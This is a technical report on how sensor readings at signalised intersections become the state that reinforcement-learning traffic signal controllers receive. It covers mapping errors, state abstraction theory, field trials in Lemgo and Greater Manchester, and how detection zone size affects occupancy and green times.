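# Verifying How Sensor Data Become the State a Learned Controller Sees

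## How a learned traffic signal controller gets its picture of the road

A traffic signal controller is the roadside computer that sets which streams of traffic at an intersection have a green light, and for how long. Most controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. A learned controller follows a rule that a program worked out by trial and error, nearly always in a simulated intersection. Both kinds work only from a short list of numbers that other equipment computes from sensor readings. The learned kind is more vulnerable to a change in what those numbers mean, because training fits its rule to one particular meaning. If the numbers mean something else on the street, the rule still returns an answer, and nothing in the answer shows that it is wrong.

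### Phases and the three kinds of control

Each road entering an intersection is called an approach and is divided into lanes for going straight or turning. Drivers facing a red signal wait behind the stop bar, a painted line across the lanes. A phase is a group of movements that can safely share a green, such as the two straight-ahead streams on the same street. A cycle is one run through all the phases, including the yellow and all-red intervals between them. *The Real Deal* (Chen, Fang and Sadeh, 2022), a review of learned signal control, describes the task as dividing green time among the phases so that the road network does well on some measure, such as the number of vehicles it carries.

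Fixed-time control repeats a plan that engineers computed from past traffic counts. Actuated control applies fixed rules to live detector signals. For example, a car waiting on a side street triggers a green light there, and further arrivals extend it. Adaptive control predicts traffic and recomputes the timings as conditions change. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (Wang, Abdulhai and Sanner, 2022) points out that the classic adaptive systems, SCATS and SCOOT, date from around 1980 and still run in cities around the world. Learned controllers are a newer type of adaptive control. A fixed-time plan needs only historical flows and turning counts, which are cheap to collect, whereas the review notes that real-time control needs elaborate live sensing and the communications and computing to support it.

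### What the detectors sense

The oldest common sensor is the inductive loop, a coil of wire under the pavement. A vehicle's metal body changes the coil's inductance, and an amplifier in the signal cabinet turns that change into an on/off signal. A loop therefore detects only metal directly above it. Chen and colleagues describe loops as cheap, accurate and unaffected by weather, but prone to wear. Video detection software finds vehicles in a camera image and estimates their positions and speeds. It works less well at night, in bad weather, or when a truck hides the car behind it. Radar units send out radio waves and calculate distance and speed from the echoes.

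Two radar units at the same intersection can detect different things. The State of Oregon's *Traffic Signal Design Manual* (2025) makes radar the default, partly because staff can move a radar zone in software, while repairing a broken loop requires a contractor. The near-range unit covers an arc of 140 feet (43 m) and can separate adjacent lanes. The far-range unit reaches about 900 feet (270 m) and tracks speed, but it misses the first 100 feet and combines all the lanes of an approach into one zone.

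A few terms apply to all of these technologies. The detection zone is the stretch of road in which a detector registers a vehicle. An actuation is the signal the detector gives while a vehicle is in the zone, and occupancy is the share of time a vehicle is in the zone. The reporting interval is the time between successive reports from a detector or controller.

### Reinforcement learning at one intersection

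Reinforcement learning is the usual method for training such a controller. A program, called the agent, acts on an environment, receives a numerical score after each action, and adjusts its rule for choosing actions to increase its total score over time. In *Towards Real-World Deployment of Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Müller, Rangras and colleagues (2021) built such an agent for a congested junction in Lemgo, a medium-sized German town. Their environment, LemgoRL, is a model of the junction in SUMO, an open-source simulator of individual cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The junction has four approaches, each with one lane for straight and right-turning traffic and another for left turns.

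Every second, the agent receives its state x, the list of numbers that its rule takes as input. For each lane, x contains the queue length, the number of approaching vehicles, their average speed, and how long the vehicle at the front has waited. For each crosswalk, it contains the waiting time of the first pedestrian. The remaining entries are the current phase, the phase that the agent last requested, and the time elapsed in each. The agent's action is a request for one of seven phases. Traffic engineers programmed a separate logic unit that checks every request and keeps the current phase if, for instance, pedestrians have not yet had their minimum green.

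The score, or reward, is

r = −Σ_l (queue_l + α_veh · wait_veh_l + α_ped · wait_ped_l)

where l runs over the incoming lanes and crosswalks, and the weights are α_veh = 1 and α_ped = 0.25. The reward rises towards zero as queues and waits shrink, and a city that wanted to favour people on foot could raise the second weight. The policy is the learned rule, here a neural network, that turns x into an action. Training adjusts it to increase the sum of future rewards, with each second counting 0.98 times as much as the one before, so that a reward 34 seconds away has about half the weight of an immediate one. A phase that lengthens one queue now can still be the right choice if it clears more traffic half a minute later.

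Each agent trained for 2,000 episodes of 70 minutes, using traffic volumes the team had counted at the real junction during one afternoon rush hour. That is about 97 days of continuous rush hour, much of it under bad control, which is why this training happens in a simulator. In 20 test episodes, vehicles waited an average of 37.9 seconds under the trained agent, 63.1 under a rule that always serves the longest queue, and 96.1 under the fixed plan.

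None of those baselines was an actuated or adaptive controller. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) criticises the field's habit of comparing its controllers with fixed-time plans. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) finds a clear gain over an actuated controller, though again at a single simulated intersection.

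In the simulator, x comes from virtual detectors that cover the last 45 metres of three approaches and the last 30 metres of the fourth, where the road bends. They resemble cameras, but trucks never block their view. The sensors installed at the real junction at the time could not supply the same information, and Müller and colleagues concluded that the junction would need additional cameras or radar.

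### One car, from the mast arm to the agent's state

Suppose a car drives up to a red light on a side street in Oregon, where a Lemgo-type agent controls the signal. A near-range radar unit on the mast arm picks up the car's echo. Where the unit was mounted and aimed determines what vegetation or tall vehicles can hide from it.

The car then enters a detection zone, which for radar is an outline in software. The standard zone at the stop bar covers about 75 feet (23 m) on side streets and about 20 feet (6 m) in the main road's through lanes. The State of Oregon leaves zones off the signal plan sheet. Instead, a regional signal timer, the engineer responsible for the signal's settings, configures them and may shorten or extend the standard lengths to suit a driveway or a wide corner.

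Timing settings then modify the detector's input. "Delay" holds the input off for a set time during red, so that a driver turning right on red does not trigger an unnecessary green. With a five-second delay, a car that has been in the zone for four seconds does not yet appear in the data. "Extend" can hold the input on for a set time after the vehicle has left, which has the same effect as a longer zone. Two other functions determine how the actuation is used. "Call" requests a green for the phase, and "count" adds one to a tally. The signal timer decides which of these functions apply to each zone.

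Inside the cabinet, a loop's wire leads to an amplifier in a rack called the detection input file, which the signal timer also configures. Radar and video signals pass through an interface device and then a Synchronous Data Link Control (SDLC) serial cable that bypasses the rack. On either route, each input has to correspond to the right phase. A mistake would assign the car to a movement it is not making, and the reading would still look normal.

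The reading then travels from the signal controller to the computer that runs the agent. According to Chen and colleagues, about 90% of US signal systems have three levels: local controllers at the intersections, field masters that each coordinate several of them, and a traffic management centre. A standard, NTCIP 1202, defines the data objects that signal controllers exchange, but how often detectors report still differs between agencies, so the reporting interval is another setting. Agencies also complain of weak connections that lose data or deliver it late.

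The Lemgo system used a shorter path. *KI zur Steuerung von Lichtsignalanlagen* (Müller, 2024) describes cameras on the signal masts with a wireless link to an edge computer, a small machine in a cabinet at the junction. The team had outages with a 60 GHz link and found 5 GHz more stable. On the edge computer, one process for each approach runs an object detector, a neural network that finds vehicles in the image and classifies them as cars, trucks, buses or two-wheelers. The team trained it on about 6,400 daytime images from 18 camera perspectives. Each process writes its results to a shared buffer. The control loop reads the buffer, assembles x, gets an action from the policy and passes it to the signal controller.

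To assemble x, a programmer must also decide the speed below which a car counts as waiting, how far back the queue extends, which lane a car straddling two lanes belongs to, and what to report when the buffer holds an old frame. The order and scale of the entries matter too. LemgoRL scales queue length with a constant of 30. If that constant is a divisor in metres, a waiting car that takes up 6 metres of lane raises one entry of x by 0.2. The policy's only other information about the car is its effect on the lane's average speed and perhaps on the lane's waiting time.

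Müller and colleagues require the state a controller receives on the street to have the same dimensions as the state it received in training. Software can test this by counting entries. This test is necessary but weak, because a list of the right length passes whether a value of 0.2 stands for one waiting car in a 45-metre zone or for something else in a 6-metre zone.

### The 2022 review and the controllers on the road

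Chen and colleagues observed that agencies configure their detectors differently. The size of the detection zone behind the stop bar varies, for example to allow for uncertainty about where vehicles stop, and detectors report at different frequencies. The researchers concluded from this that the field has important work to do in verifying how readings from real detectors become the numbers in the agent's state.

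They also cited now-dated figures from an earlier survey of 26 years of research. Queue length was the most common element of the state, at 38%, followed by the current phase at 11%, the number of vehicles at 10%, and positions and speeds at 6% each. A simulator can provide an exact queue length, but a loop at the stop bar registers only that something is above it. On a real street, queue length would therefore have to be reconstructed from sensor data, yet 67% of the papers surveyed named no particular data source. In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) also start from the premise that real agents read sensors rather than the full state of the road, and they write that policies trained in simulators often fail once deployed.

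A learned signal controller had been running in trials for two years when Chen and colleagues wrote in their 2022 review that, to their knowledge, nobody had ever deployed one. Traffic Technology Today (2020) reported that a system from the British sensor company Vivacity Labs went live in Greater Manchester in early 2020 and was controlling three neighbouring junctions in Salford by September. The company's own account, *Three years of developing AI for traffic signals* (Highways News, 2021), confirms that the system was trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. By then, a single agent had controlled five junctions at once, and in a comparison test at another site the system had run from 7 am to 7 pm without constant human monitoring. The 2022 statement is easier to defend if "deployed" means permanent service rather than a trial.

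The Lemgo agent was also used on the street. *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht* (2022), a press release from the project's research institute, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA, reports an average cut in vehicle travel time of about 10%. It also calls the deployment a world first, which the Manchester trials contradict. The project had planned for ten signals but was limited to one because of the work needed to upgrade the junctions. The 10% figure comes from nine comparisons with the conventional control, each lasting from one to several hours, in periods that Müller chose for their similar traffic volumes. The junction's cameras supplied both the travel times and the agent's input, so a camera error could have affected both the control and its evaluation. Because cars could also queue beyond the cameras' view, the team checked Google's data from moving vehicles for 300 metres in each direction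 and found a reduction there too.

Results from Cambridge are more modest. Connecting Cambridgeshire, a public-sector body, reports that the Vivacity system managed vehicle congestion as well as MOVA, an established British system for single junctions, and benefited walking and cycling. It also lists a single-junction trial in Peterborough and four years of trials at 15 junctions in Greater Manchester, where journey times at one Salford junction fell by 23% in 2021. The systems used for comparison may explain much of the difference between the Salford and Cambridge results. The company, now styled VivaCity, says the outside evaluators in Cambridge used a recently validated version of MOVA, whereas its 2021 account in Highways News describes older systems that often lose up to 30% of their performance as their calibration ages. The company has since offered the product to councils through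 an early adopter programme.

The largest reported deployment uses a language model with three billion parameters, trained partly by reinforcement learning. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) report that their model now manages signals affecting more than 55,000 drivers a day and has shortened average queues by more than 5%. Some of them work for PCITECH, a technology company. They also write that field deployment of learned signal control "remains rare".

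Other projects that sound similar work differently or control something other than signals. The US Department of Transportation (2026) describes an "AI-based" signal controller, in service since August 2025, that runs live traffic simulations up to ten times a second and picks the best of the allowable signal plans. This kind of search at decision time does not require a learned policy. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) describes learned policies that set speed limits on Interstate 24.

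Learned signal control is in use at a small number of junctions, and developers disagree about how easily it will spread. Zou and colleagues say that their model transfers unchanged to new road networks. The Lemgo team expects to retrain its neural network for every junction, according to Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Whitepaper KI4LSA* (2023). A follow-up, Fraunhofer IOSB-INA's *Project KISLEK*, aims at several connected junctions. The white paper also found that local administrations, and to a large extent the licensing authorities, were not yet prepared to assess such systems. For now, the people who install these systems have to do much of the checking of what the numbers mean.

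## What the state mapping is, and why it needs checking

The state mapping is the whole chain that turns the true situation on the road into the numbers a controller receives:

x = f(h_c(s))

The true situation s covers every vehicle and pedestrian near the junction, the current phase, and enough recent history to determine things such as how long a car has waited. The detector configuration c covers where each sensor points, how large its zones are, which lane each input belongs to, how often it reports and any delay on its output. The function h_c maps s to the raw readings that detectors with configuration c produce. The function f turns those readings into the agent's state x by counting, averaging, scaling and putting the results in a fixed order.

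*Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) uses almost the same form for a simulated robot that stacks blocks. Its "perceptual function" takes a state of the world and a sensor configuration and returns an internal state. The robot can change its own configuration to get a second view of the same blocks. At a road junction, an engineer chooses the configuration c, and the agent has only one view.

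The simulator computed the controller's state during training as x = f_train(h_c,train(s)), but the street equipment computes it as x = f_field(h_c,field(s)). Most problems come from treating these two mappings as the same.

### Fidelity, consistency and sufficiency

A mapping can be right or wrong in three separate ways.

Fidelity means that each number equals the quantity it is named after, allowing for scale. An entry named "queue in the northbound left-turn lane" should match the queue in that lane. Testing this requires ground truth, which is a measurement of the road made independently of the detectors under test, and a definition of the quantity. *Quantifying the Impact of Non-Stationarity in Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2020) counts a vehicle as queued when it moves at less than 0.1 metres per second. A camera system with a threshold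 of 5 km/h would report a longer queue on the same road, and both numbers would be faithful to their own definitions.

Consistency means that the number has the same meaning in training and deployment. For every situation s that occurs, f_train(h_c,train(s)) should equal f_field(h_c,field(s)). Real detectors make random errors, so the same situation can produce different readings. Consistency then requires each reading to have the same probability in training and deployment or, more practically, readings to stay within a stated bound. Some researchers call such a bound a perception contract.

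A mapping is sufficient if it keeps situations that need different actions distinct. If s₁ and s₂ produce the same x, at least one action must be best in both. Sufficiency depends on the task as well as the mapping. For example, a list of vehicle queues might be enough for a signal that serves only cars but not for one that also serves a crosswalk.

A policy can work well without fidelity if its mapping is consistent and sufficient. Fidelity still matters when an engineer reads the logs or a hand-written safety rule uses the same numbers. It is also the easiest way to make the mapping consistent, because a simulator normally supplies the exact value.

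### Aliasing and the theory of state abstraction

Every useful mapping discards some information. A signal controller doesn't need to know the colour of a car, and including it in the state would only slow learning. The theory of state abstraction deals with which details a mapping can safely drop. The dissertation *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines a state abstraction as a function that assigns each true state to an abstract one. It gives the example of an agent walking down a wide hallway to an exit at the far end, which needs to know how far along it is but not how far it is from the side walls. If the configuration is fixed and the detectors make no errors, f(h_c(s)) is a state abstraction in this sense.

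Aliasing here means the harmful case, in which two situations that require different actions produce the same x. Whitehead and Ballard use the term more broadly, for any overlap between world states and internal states, and point out that this overlap can help when it removes irrelevant variation.

How much may a mapping merge? Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted abstractions by what the merged states must have in common. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next.) Their scheme relies on the action value Q*(s, a), the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. From strictest to loosest, the merged states must share:

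- the same immediate rewards and the same chances of moving to each abstract state
- the same action values under every policy
- the same optimal action values Q*
- the same best action and the same value for it
- only the same best action

The same three researchers summarise the consequences in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. Under the first four conditions, an optimal policy for the merged states is also optimal for the real ones. Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates action values from experience, reaches an optimal policy under the first three. Under the fourth, its estimates may never settle unless the agent behaves in a fixed way while learning, but they still identify the right actions. When merged states share only their best action, Q-learning can settle on a worse policy, though methods that search for a policy directly may still succeed.

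Sufficiency as defined above is the loosest of these conditions. It ensures that a good policy exists, but not that a given algorithm will find it. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* makes the same distinction, explaining that an algorithm can learn only the policies that the abstract states can represent, and may fail to learn even those.

Whitehead and Ballard show how this happens. Their agent stands on a line of eight positions with a reward of 5,000 at the right-hand end, so stepping right is always best. With a discount factor of 0.8 per step, the third position is worth 2,048 and the sixth is worth 4,000. The agent's sensors can't tell these two apart. The best action is the same in both, but Q-learning averages their values, which makes the third position seem worth more than it is. At the fourth position, the agent learns to step back to the third, as though the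 goal were close. The agent started with the optimal policy, moved away from it and never settled on another. Whitehead and Ballard therefore call an internal state "consistent" only if the situations it represents share both a best action and the value of that action, which is a stronger form of what this report calls sufficiency.

No two situations on a real road are exactly alike. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that theories requiring exact equivalence allow few states to be merged in such environments, so they study approximate merging. If the optimal action values of merged states differ by at most ε, the resulting loss is at most 2ε·RMax/(1−γ)², where RMax is the largest possible reward and γ is the discount factor. With the Lemgo agent's discount factor of 0.98, the bound is 5,000 × ε × RMax, which is far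 too loose to help an engineer choose a detector.

When the mapping assigns the same state to situations that do need different actions, the standard model is a partially observable Markov decision process. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the agent receives an observation o with probability Pr(o | s) when the true state is s, and tracks how likely each true state is. Tracking these probabilities takes a lot of computation, and many controllers instead treat the latest observation as the state.

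In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan calculated how much reward this shortcut can lose with only two states. In one state, action A earns R and leads to the other state, where action B earns R and leads back. The wrong action loses R and leaves the state unchanged. An agent that can tell the states apart earns R at every step. If both look the same, a fixed rule has to repeat one action forever, so at best it earns R once and then loses R at every later step. This reduces the discounted reward by 2γR/(1−γ), or 98R at a discount factor of 0.98. Choosing at random would break even on average. Alternating between A and B would solve the problem almost completely, but it requires remembering the previous action. The Lemgo agent has a little memory of this sort, because its state includes the phase it last requested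 and the time elapsed.

This is a deliberately constructed worst case. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that policies without memory can do fairly well in many partially observable tasks, although Q-learning often does poorly in them. The theory shows that aliasing can be ruinous, but how much harm it does at a particular junction has to be measured.

### Hard cases

The three properties come apart in cases that an installer could plausibly meet.

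| Case | Fidelity | Consistency | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate detectors for two lanes, with their inputs swapped in the field | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| One accurate detector feeding the entries for two lanes | Fails | Fails | Usually fails |
| Queue estimate always two cars too high, in training and field alike | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| Exact count of stopped cars that omits approaching cars | Holds | Holds | Fails |

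When inputs are swapped, x still contains every queue, so a new policy trained on the swapped list could do as well as the old one did on the correct list. The existing policy, however, will give green to the wrong street. If one detector feeds two entries, the other lane's queue is missing from x, and retraining cannot recover it.

A queue reading that is always two cars too high is harmless to a policy trained with that same error, because "two" has always meant an empty lane. Some engineers even prefer overestimates. Chen and colleagues report that the developers of SURTRAC, an adaptive controller that does not use reinforcement learning, accepted them because they give the algorithm some buffer time. If a technician corrects the error on the street after the policy has been trained, the readings become more accurate but the controller gets worse, since a real queue of two now produces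 the reading that used to mean an empty lane. A repair that improves fidelity can destroy consistency, so any change to a detector after training requires rechecking the mapping.

In the last case, every number is correct. For example, four cars may be stopped on a side street and none on the main road. If ten cars are about to reach the junction on the main road, it may be best to keep the main road green for a few more seconds. If no cars are coming on the main road, the side street should get a green light immediately. The count of stopped cars is the same in both situations.

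Alegre and colleagues tested this omission on a simulated grid of 16 intersections, with one Q-learning agent at each. Some agents received the queue of stopped cars and the traffic density, which includes moving cars, for each phase. Others received only the queue. The queue-only agents learned faster because they had fewer states to explore, but they settled at longer waiting times. The researchers then alternated the traffic between a balanced pattern and one that was heavier on the west–east streets. By the third switch, both kinds of agent had already encountered both patterns. The agents with density data showed no visible disruption, while the queue-only agents had to learn the pattern again.

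Grouping queue lengths more coarsely had a similar effect. With four levels instead of ten, total waiting time rose to as much as three times that of the ten-level agents after one of the switches. The simulator's underlying counts were exact, so better detectors would not have helped.

More detail does not always improve performance, though. Chen and colleagues cite one study in which occupancy and speed, which loop detectors can supply, gave almost the same performance as exact vehicle positions, and another in which a simple list of counts and phases outperformed detailed images. The state needs to include the facts on which the best action depends.

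### Checking the detector, the policy or the mapping

In a detector check, a technician watches cars enter the sensor's zone and confirms that each one produces an actuation. A policy check feeds states to the trained rule and examines the resulting decisions or waiting times, as Müller and colleagues did in simulation. Neither check covers the step that turns sensor data into those states.

Suppose an input has a five-second delay during red. The detector still passes its test because it registers every car, and the policy passes its test because it performs well in the simulator, where virtual detectors reported each car immediately. But on the street, every car that arrives on red is missing from x for its first five seconds.

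Checking the mapping requires recording the true situation independently, working out what x would have been under the training definition, and comparing that with the x the agent received at the same moment. The mapping can pass this check when the detector fails its own, and the reverse can also happen. A detector that misses one car in ten would fail many acceptance tests, but the mapping is consistent if the simulator missed the same kinds of cars at the same rate. Even a flawless mapping does not improve a badly trained policy.

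### The argument for checking

The case for a separate check rests on four premises.

The policy learned from the simulator what each number means. A neural network receives no labels or units, so it can learn only how a value of, say, 0.2 in the seventh position was statistically related in training to the rewards that followed each action. Chen and colleagues call the simulated inputs in several studies "sanitized" because they contain none of the noise or failures of real detectors.

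Field equipment computes the numbers under other settings, since zone sizes and reporting intervals differ between agencies. Those settings suited conventional control, so the engineers who chose them did not necessarily make a mistake.

The policy cannot detect the change because its action depends only on x. If two situations produce the same x, it responds identically to both. Whitehead and Ballard make the same point about their robot, whose decision-making part has access only to the internal representation. A separate program could flag values that never occurred in training, or sequences that make no physical sense, such as a queue that vanishes during a red light. But a wrong value within the normal range passes such tests.

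The policy's actions then affect its later inputs. If it gives a street too little green time because half the cars there go uncounted, the queue grows. A well-trained policy kept queues short for most of its later training, so it encountered fewer long ones. One wrong reading can therefore lead to situations the controller is poorly trained for, even if later readings are correct.

If all four premises hold, good results in the simulator are weak evidence of performance on the street until someone has compared the mappings. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) express in logical form the general rule that a property proved for a model carries over to the real system only if the assumptions connecting the two are true. They surveyed 104 papers on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and labelled the assumptions behind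 each claimed guarantee. Sensing and perception made up 8.5% of the labels, against 53.8% for assumptions about models. They conclude that accurate sensing is an unstated assumption in many analyses. The survey was not specifically about traffic control, but Chen and colleagues found the same habit among traffic signal researchers, most of whom named no data source.

Not every mismatch is necessarily serious. Some policies tolerate a lot of variation, particularly if they were trained on it, but an installer still has to find out whether the site is within the range covered in training.

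### Does feedback correct the error?

A signal controller acts every few seconds, so one might expect it to recover from its mistakes. If it keeps a street on red too long, the queue grows, the sensor reading rises, and the street eventually gets a green light.

This is partly true. Suppose a simple rule gives the green to whichever of two streets appears to have the longer queue, but the detector on the side street counts only half the cars. The side street then gets the green only once its queue is more than twice as long as the other. The feedback keeps the queue from growing without limit, but it does not remove the error, so drivers on the side street still wait longer than they should even though the system looks stable.

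Feedback helps only if the reading rises with the queue it represents. A detector stuck at zero provides no feedback, and swapped inputs make feedback harmful. Suppose there are eight cars on the side street and two on the main road. With the inputs swapped, the eight cars are counted on the main road, so the rule gives the main road the green. The main road empties while the side street's queue grows to twelve. The main road's reading therefore rises to twelve, which favors keeping it green even more strongly. A maximum green time, such as the 50 seconds Alegre and colleagues imposed on their agents, would limit the damage, but a learned controller with swapped inputs would then act something like a fixed-time plan with poor timings.

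### Does retraining on site make the check unnecessary?

If the policy were trained on readings from the street, training and deployment would use the same mapping. Retraining restores consistency as long as nobody changes the settings afterwards. It would also correct for the swapped inputs.

Retraining is slow, and on the street real drivers would have to put up with the agent's mistakes while it learned. The Lemgo agent needed about three months of simulated rush hour. Retraining also cannot restore information that the mapping has discarded. The queue-only agents in the experiment by Alegre and colleagues kept learning throughout but still fell behind when the traffic changed. Singh and colleagues proved that under aliasing, the values Q-learning arrives at depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning, so two training runs at the same junction could end with different policies.

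A faulty mapping can corrupt the reward the agent learns from as well as the state it receives. In the research that Chen and colleagues reviewed, queue length is the most common element of the state. It is also the most common basis for the reward, used in 30% of papers. Another 13% use delays and 9% use waiting times. A simulator can compute all of these exactly, but on the street the reward has to come from sensors, often the same ones that supply x.

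The Lemgo reward subtracts the queue in every lane with equal weight. If a camera counts only half the cars in the left-turn lane, ten waiting drivers there reduce the reward only as much as five drivers elsewhere. The fault halves the weight of left-turning drivers' queues, though no one chose this. If the count is stuck at zero, the queue in that lane doesn't reduce the reward at all. In a reward based on queues alone, once a queue extends beyond the detection zone, additional cars don't reduce the reward any further.

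Faults do this kind of harm when they change how much a driver in one place affects the reward compared with a driver in another. Some faults don't have this effect. If a queue always reads two cars too long, the reward falls by the same amount every second whatever the agent does, so the ranking of policies over a fixed period doesn't change. Similarly, swapping two lanes doesn't change the sum of their queues.

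Such a fault is hard to notice from the training record. The measured reward leaves out the neglected lane, so the reward curve still rises as the agent gets better at maximising it. The experiments by Alegre and colleagues avoided this problem because their reward came from the simulator's exact waiting times, even when the agents' state was incomplete. Their results therefore reflect damage to the state alone, and a street system whose reward shared the fault could do worse.

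A reward from an independent source would break the link. Connected cars could provide one, since they transmit their own position and speed, but Chen and colleagues noted in 2022 that few vehicles did so. An installer who plans to retrain using the junction's own detectors therefore has to check the mapping first.

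## Detection zones: how their size and position change the state

Agencies use many combinations of detection zone length and distance from the stop bar. In *Prediction of Safety Opportunities Using Automated Traffic Signal Performance Measures*, Abdel-Aty, Islam and colleagues (2025) sorted 1,817 signalised intersections in central Florida by their detectors. They used four yes-or-no questions about each phase, such as whether it had a detector at the stop bar and whether it had one farther back, and found more than 500 arrangements. None of the questions covered zone length, so the number of distinct configurations must be higher.

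### Why agencies choose different zones

In conventional control, a detection zone's length depends largely on its purpose. A side street in Oregon gets a green only if a detector registers a vehicle there. The State of Oregon therefore uses its long standard zone on side streets and in the main road's left-turn lanes, where detection has to trigger the green and then extend it while the queue moves off. The main road's through lanes get a green whether or not anyone is waiting, and their short zone is used to collect performance data. The long zone has room for three stopped cars and the short one for a single car, although the main road often carries more traffic. An agent that treated both readings as queue lengths would badly underestimate the queues in the main road's through lanes.

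Speed matters too. The Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Detector Handbook* (2006), an old but detailed American guide, gives a formula for zones on approaches slower than about 50 km/h:

L = 0.277 · S · (3 − PT) − 5.5

Here L is the zone length in metres, S is the approach speed in km/h, and 5.5 metres is the length of an average vehicle. PT is the passage time, the number of seconds the controller holds the green after the zone empties. The zone length is chosen so that the green ends when a three-second gap appears in the traffic. At 40 km/h the formula gives a zone of 28 metres if the passage time is zero and 17 metres if it is one second. Two engineers who want the same signal behaviour can therefore install zones that differ in length by 11 metres.

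The dilemma zone is the stretch of a faster road where a driver who sees the light turn yellow may be unsure whether to brake or carry on. For traffic at 64 km/h, the handbook places it between 37 and 87 metres from the intersection. Agencies put small detectors upstream so the controller can avoid ending the green while a car is in the dilemma zone.

Drivers waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic often roll past the stop bar. If the detection zone ends at the bar, the controller may miss a driver who is still waiting and skip the left-turn arrow in the next cycle. Some agencies extend their loops up to 2 metres beyond the bar for this reason.

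Cost and technology account for much of the remaining variation. *Impact of Traffic Signal Controller Settings on the Use of Advanced Detection* (Sunkari, Bibeka and colleagues, 2019) reports that Texas agencies generally look for adequate detection with the least installation cost and new cabling. In left-turn lanes, they use loops of 12 to 18 metres, video zones of two to four car lengths, and radar zones of about 46 metres. A long loop is expensive and breaks when the pavement cracks, so many agencies lay a row of short ones instead. Four 1.8-metre loops, spaced about 3 metres apart, act as a single zone of roughly 16 metres because a car is too long to fit in the gaps.

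| Source | Zone at the stop bar | Detection farther back |
|---|---|---|
| State of Oregon | 23 m on side streets and in left-turn lanes; 6 m in main-road through lanes | Radar reaching 140 m for speeds up to 55 mph (89 km/h), or about 270 m for faster or truck-heavy roads |
| Sunkari and colleagues, typical Texas high-speed design | 12 m | Two or three 1.8 m detectors, between 64 and 183 m from the stop bar |
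| Federal Highway Administration | Long loops of 6 to 24 m or more; 37 to 76 m in one jurisdiction | Small loops 12 to 52 m back on slower roads; typically about 120 m on fast ones |

The handbook itself considers the 76-metre design excessive. At the other extreme, its most common loop is only 1.8 metres long.

A sensor's maximum range is a poor guide to the detection zone in use, because an engineer can draw a short zone within a long field of view. Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive traffic signal control optimization using a novel road partition*, give a usual range of 5 to 20 metres for video, while Sunkari and colleagues describe a commercial camera unit with a stated video range of 400 feet (122 m).

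### How long a vehicle occupies a zone

A detector switches on when a vehicle's front bumper enters the zone and off when its rear bumper leaves. In between, the vehicle travels the length of the zone plus its own length. If ℓ is the vehicle's length, L the zone's length and v a constant speed, the zone is occupied for

t = (ℓ + L) / v

The handbook's design formula is the same equation solved for L, with t set to three seconds minus the passage time.

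Suppose 300 cars an hour, each 4.5 metres long, drive through a detection zone at 10 metres per second. If the zone is 2 metres long, each car occupies it for (4.5 + 2)/10 = 0.65 seconds. Over an hour that comes to 195 seconds, an occupancy of 5.4%. If the zone is 20 metres long, each car occupies it for 2.45 seconds, and the hourly total is 735 seconds, or 20.4%. The longer zone gives almost four times the occupancy for the same traffic. A policy trained on the short zone could respond to the higher reading as if the road were much busier.

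This error is fairly easy to correct. Multiplying the long zone's occupancy by 6.5/24.5, or about 0.27, recovers the short zone's value, and the function f can include that factor. An engineer who compared only the zone lengths would use 0.1 instead. The factor also depends on vehicle length. A 16-metre truck occupies the two zones for 1.8 and 3.6 seconds, which gives a factor of 0.5, so a correction worked out for cars will be wrong on a road with many trucks.

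Cameras complicate the calculation because a vehicle hides some of the road behind it. If a camera is 10 metres above the road, a car 30 metres away with a rear 1.5 metres high hides about 5 metres of pavement behind it. A truck 4 metres high in the same place hides 20 metres. If the software treats hidden pavement as occupied, the vehicle is in effect that much longer. Sunkari and colleagues modelled how this kind of occlusion affects detector length separately for cars and trucks.

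The correction also assumes that one car leaves the zone before the next one enters. If two are inside together, the detector counts the time they overlap only once. This makes little difference at 300 cars an hour arriving at random, when the 20-metre zone would read about 18.5% instead of 20.4%. At 1,800 evenly spaced cars an hour, a new car arrives every 2 seconds but needs 2.45 seconds to clear the zone, so the zone is never empty and reads 100%. It would also read 100% at 1,500 cars an hour, so no correction factor can recover the flow from its occupancy. The 2-metre zone still distinguishes the two flows, at about 33% and 27%.

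A car standing on a detector for a whole red produces 100% occupancy whether the zone is 2 or 20 metres long, so the simple conversion applies only to moving, fairly light traffic. Stop-bar detectors seldom register such traffic during a red.

### Zone length also sets the green time

An exercise in the textbook *Traffic Signal Systems Operations and Design* shows how zone length affects actuated control. Students watch two simulations of an approach where four cars are waiting. One has a 22-foot (6.7 m) detection zone and the other a 66-foot (20 m) zone, both ending at the stop bar. The minimum green and the extension time are zero, so the light stays green only while a vehicle is in the zone, up to the maximum green.

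The green begins just before 50 seconds. In the exercise, students look at the short zone at about 54 seconds and the long zone at 60 to 61 seconds, then explain why each green ended. Those times suggest that the same queue got a green of roughly 4 seconds with the short zone and 11 seconds with the long one.

The gaps between cars explain the difference. According to the handbook, cars in a moving queue follow each other 2 to 3 seconds apart. At 2.3 seconds and 5 metres per second, their front bumpers are 11.5 metres apart, so the gap between 4.5-metre cars is 7 metres. That is just enough to empty a 6.7-metre zone, so the green can end while drivers are still waiting behind the zone. A 20-metre zone would stay occupied until a much larger gap appeared.

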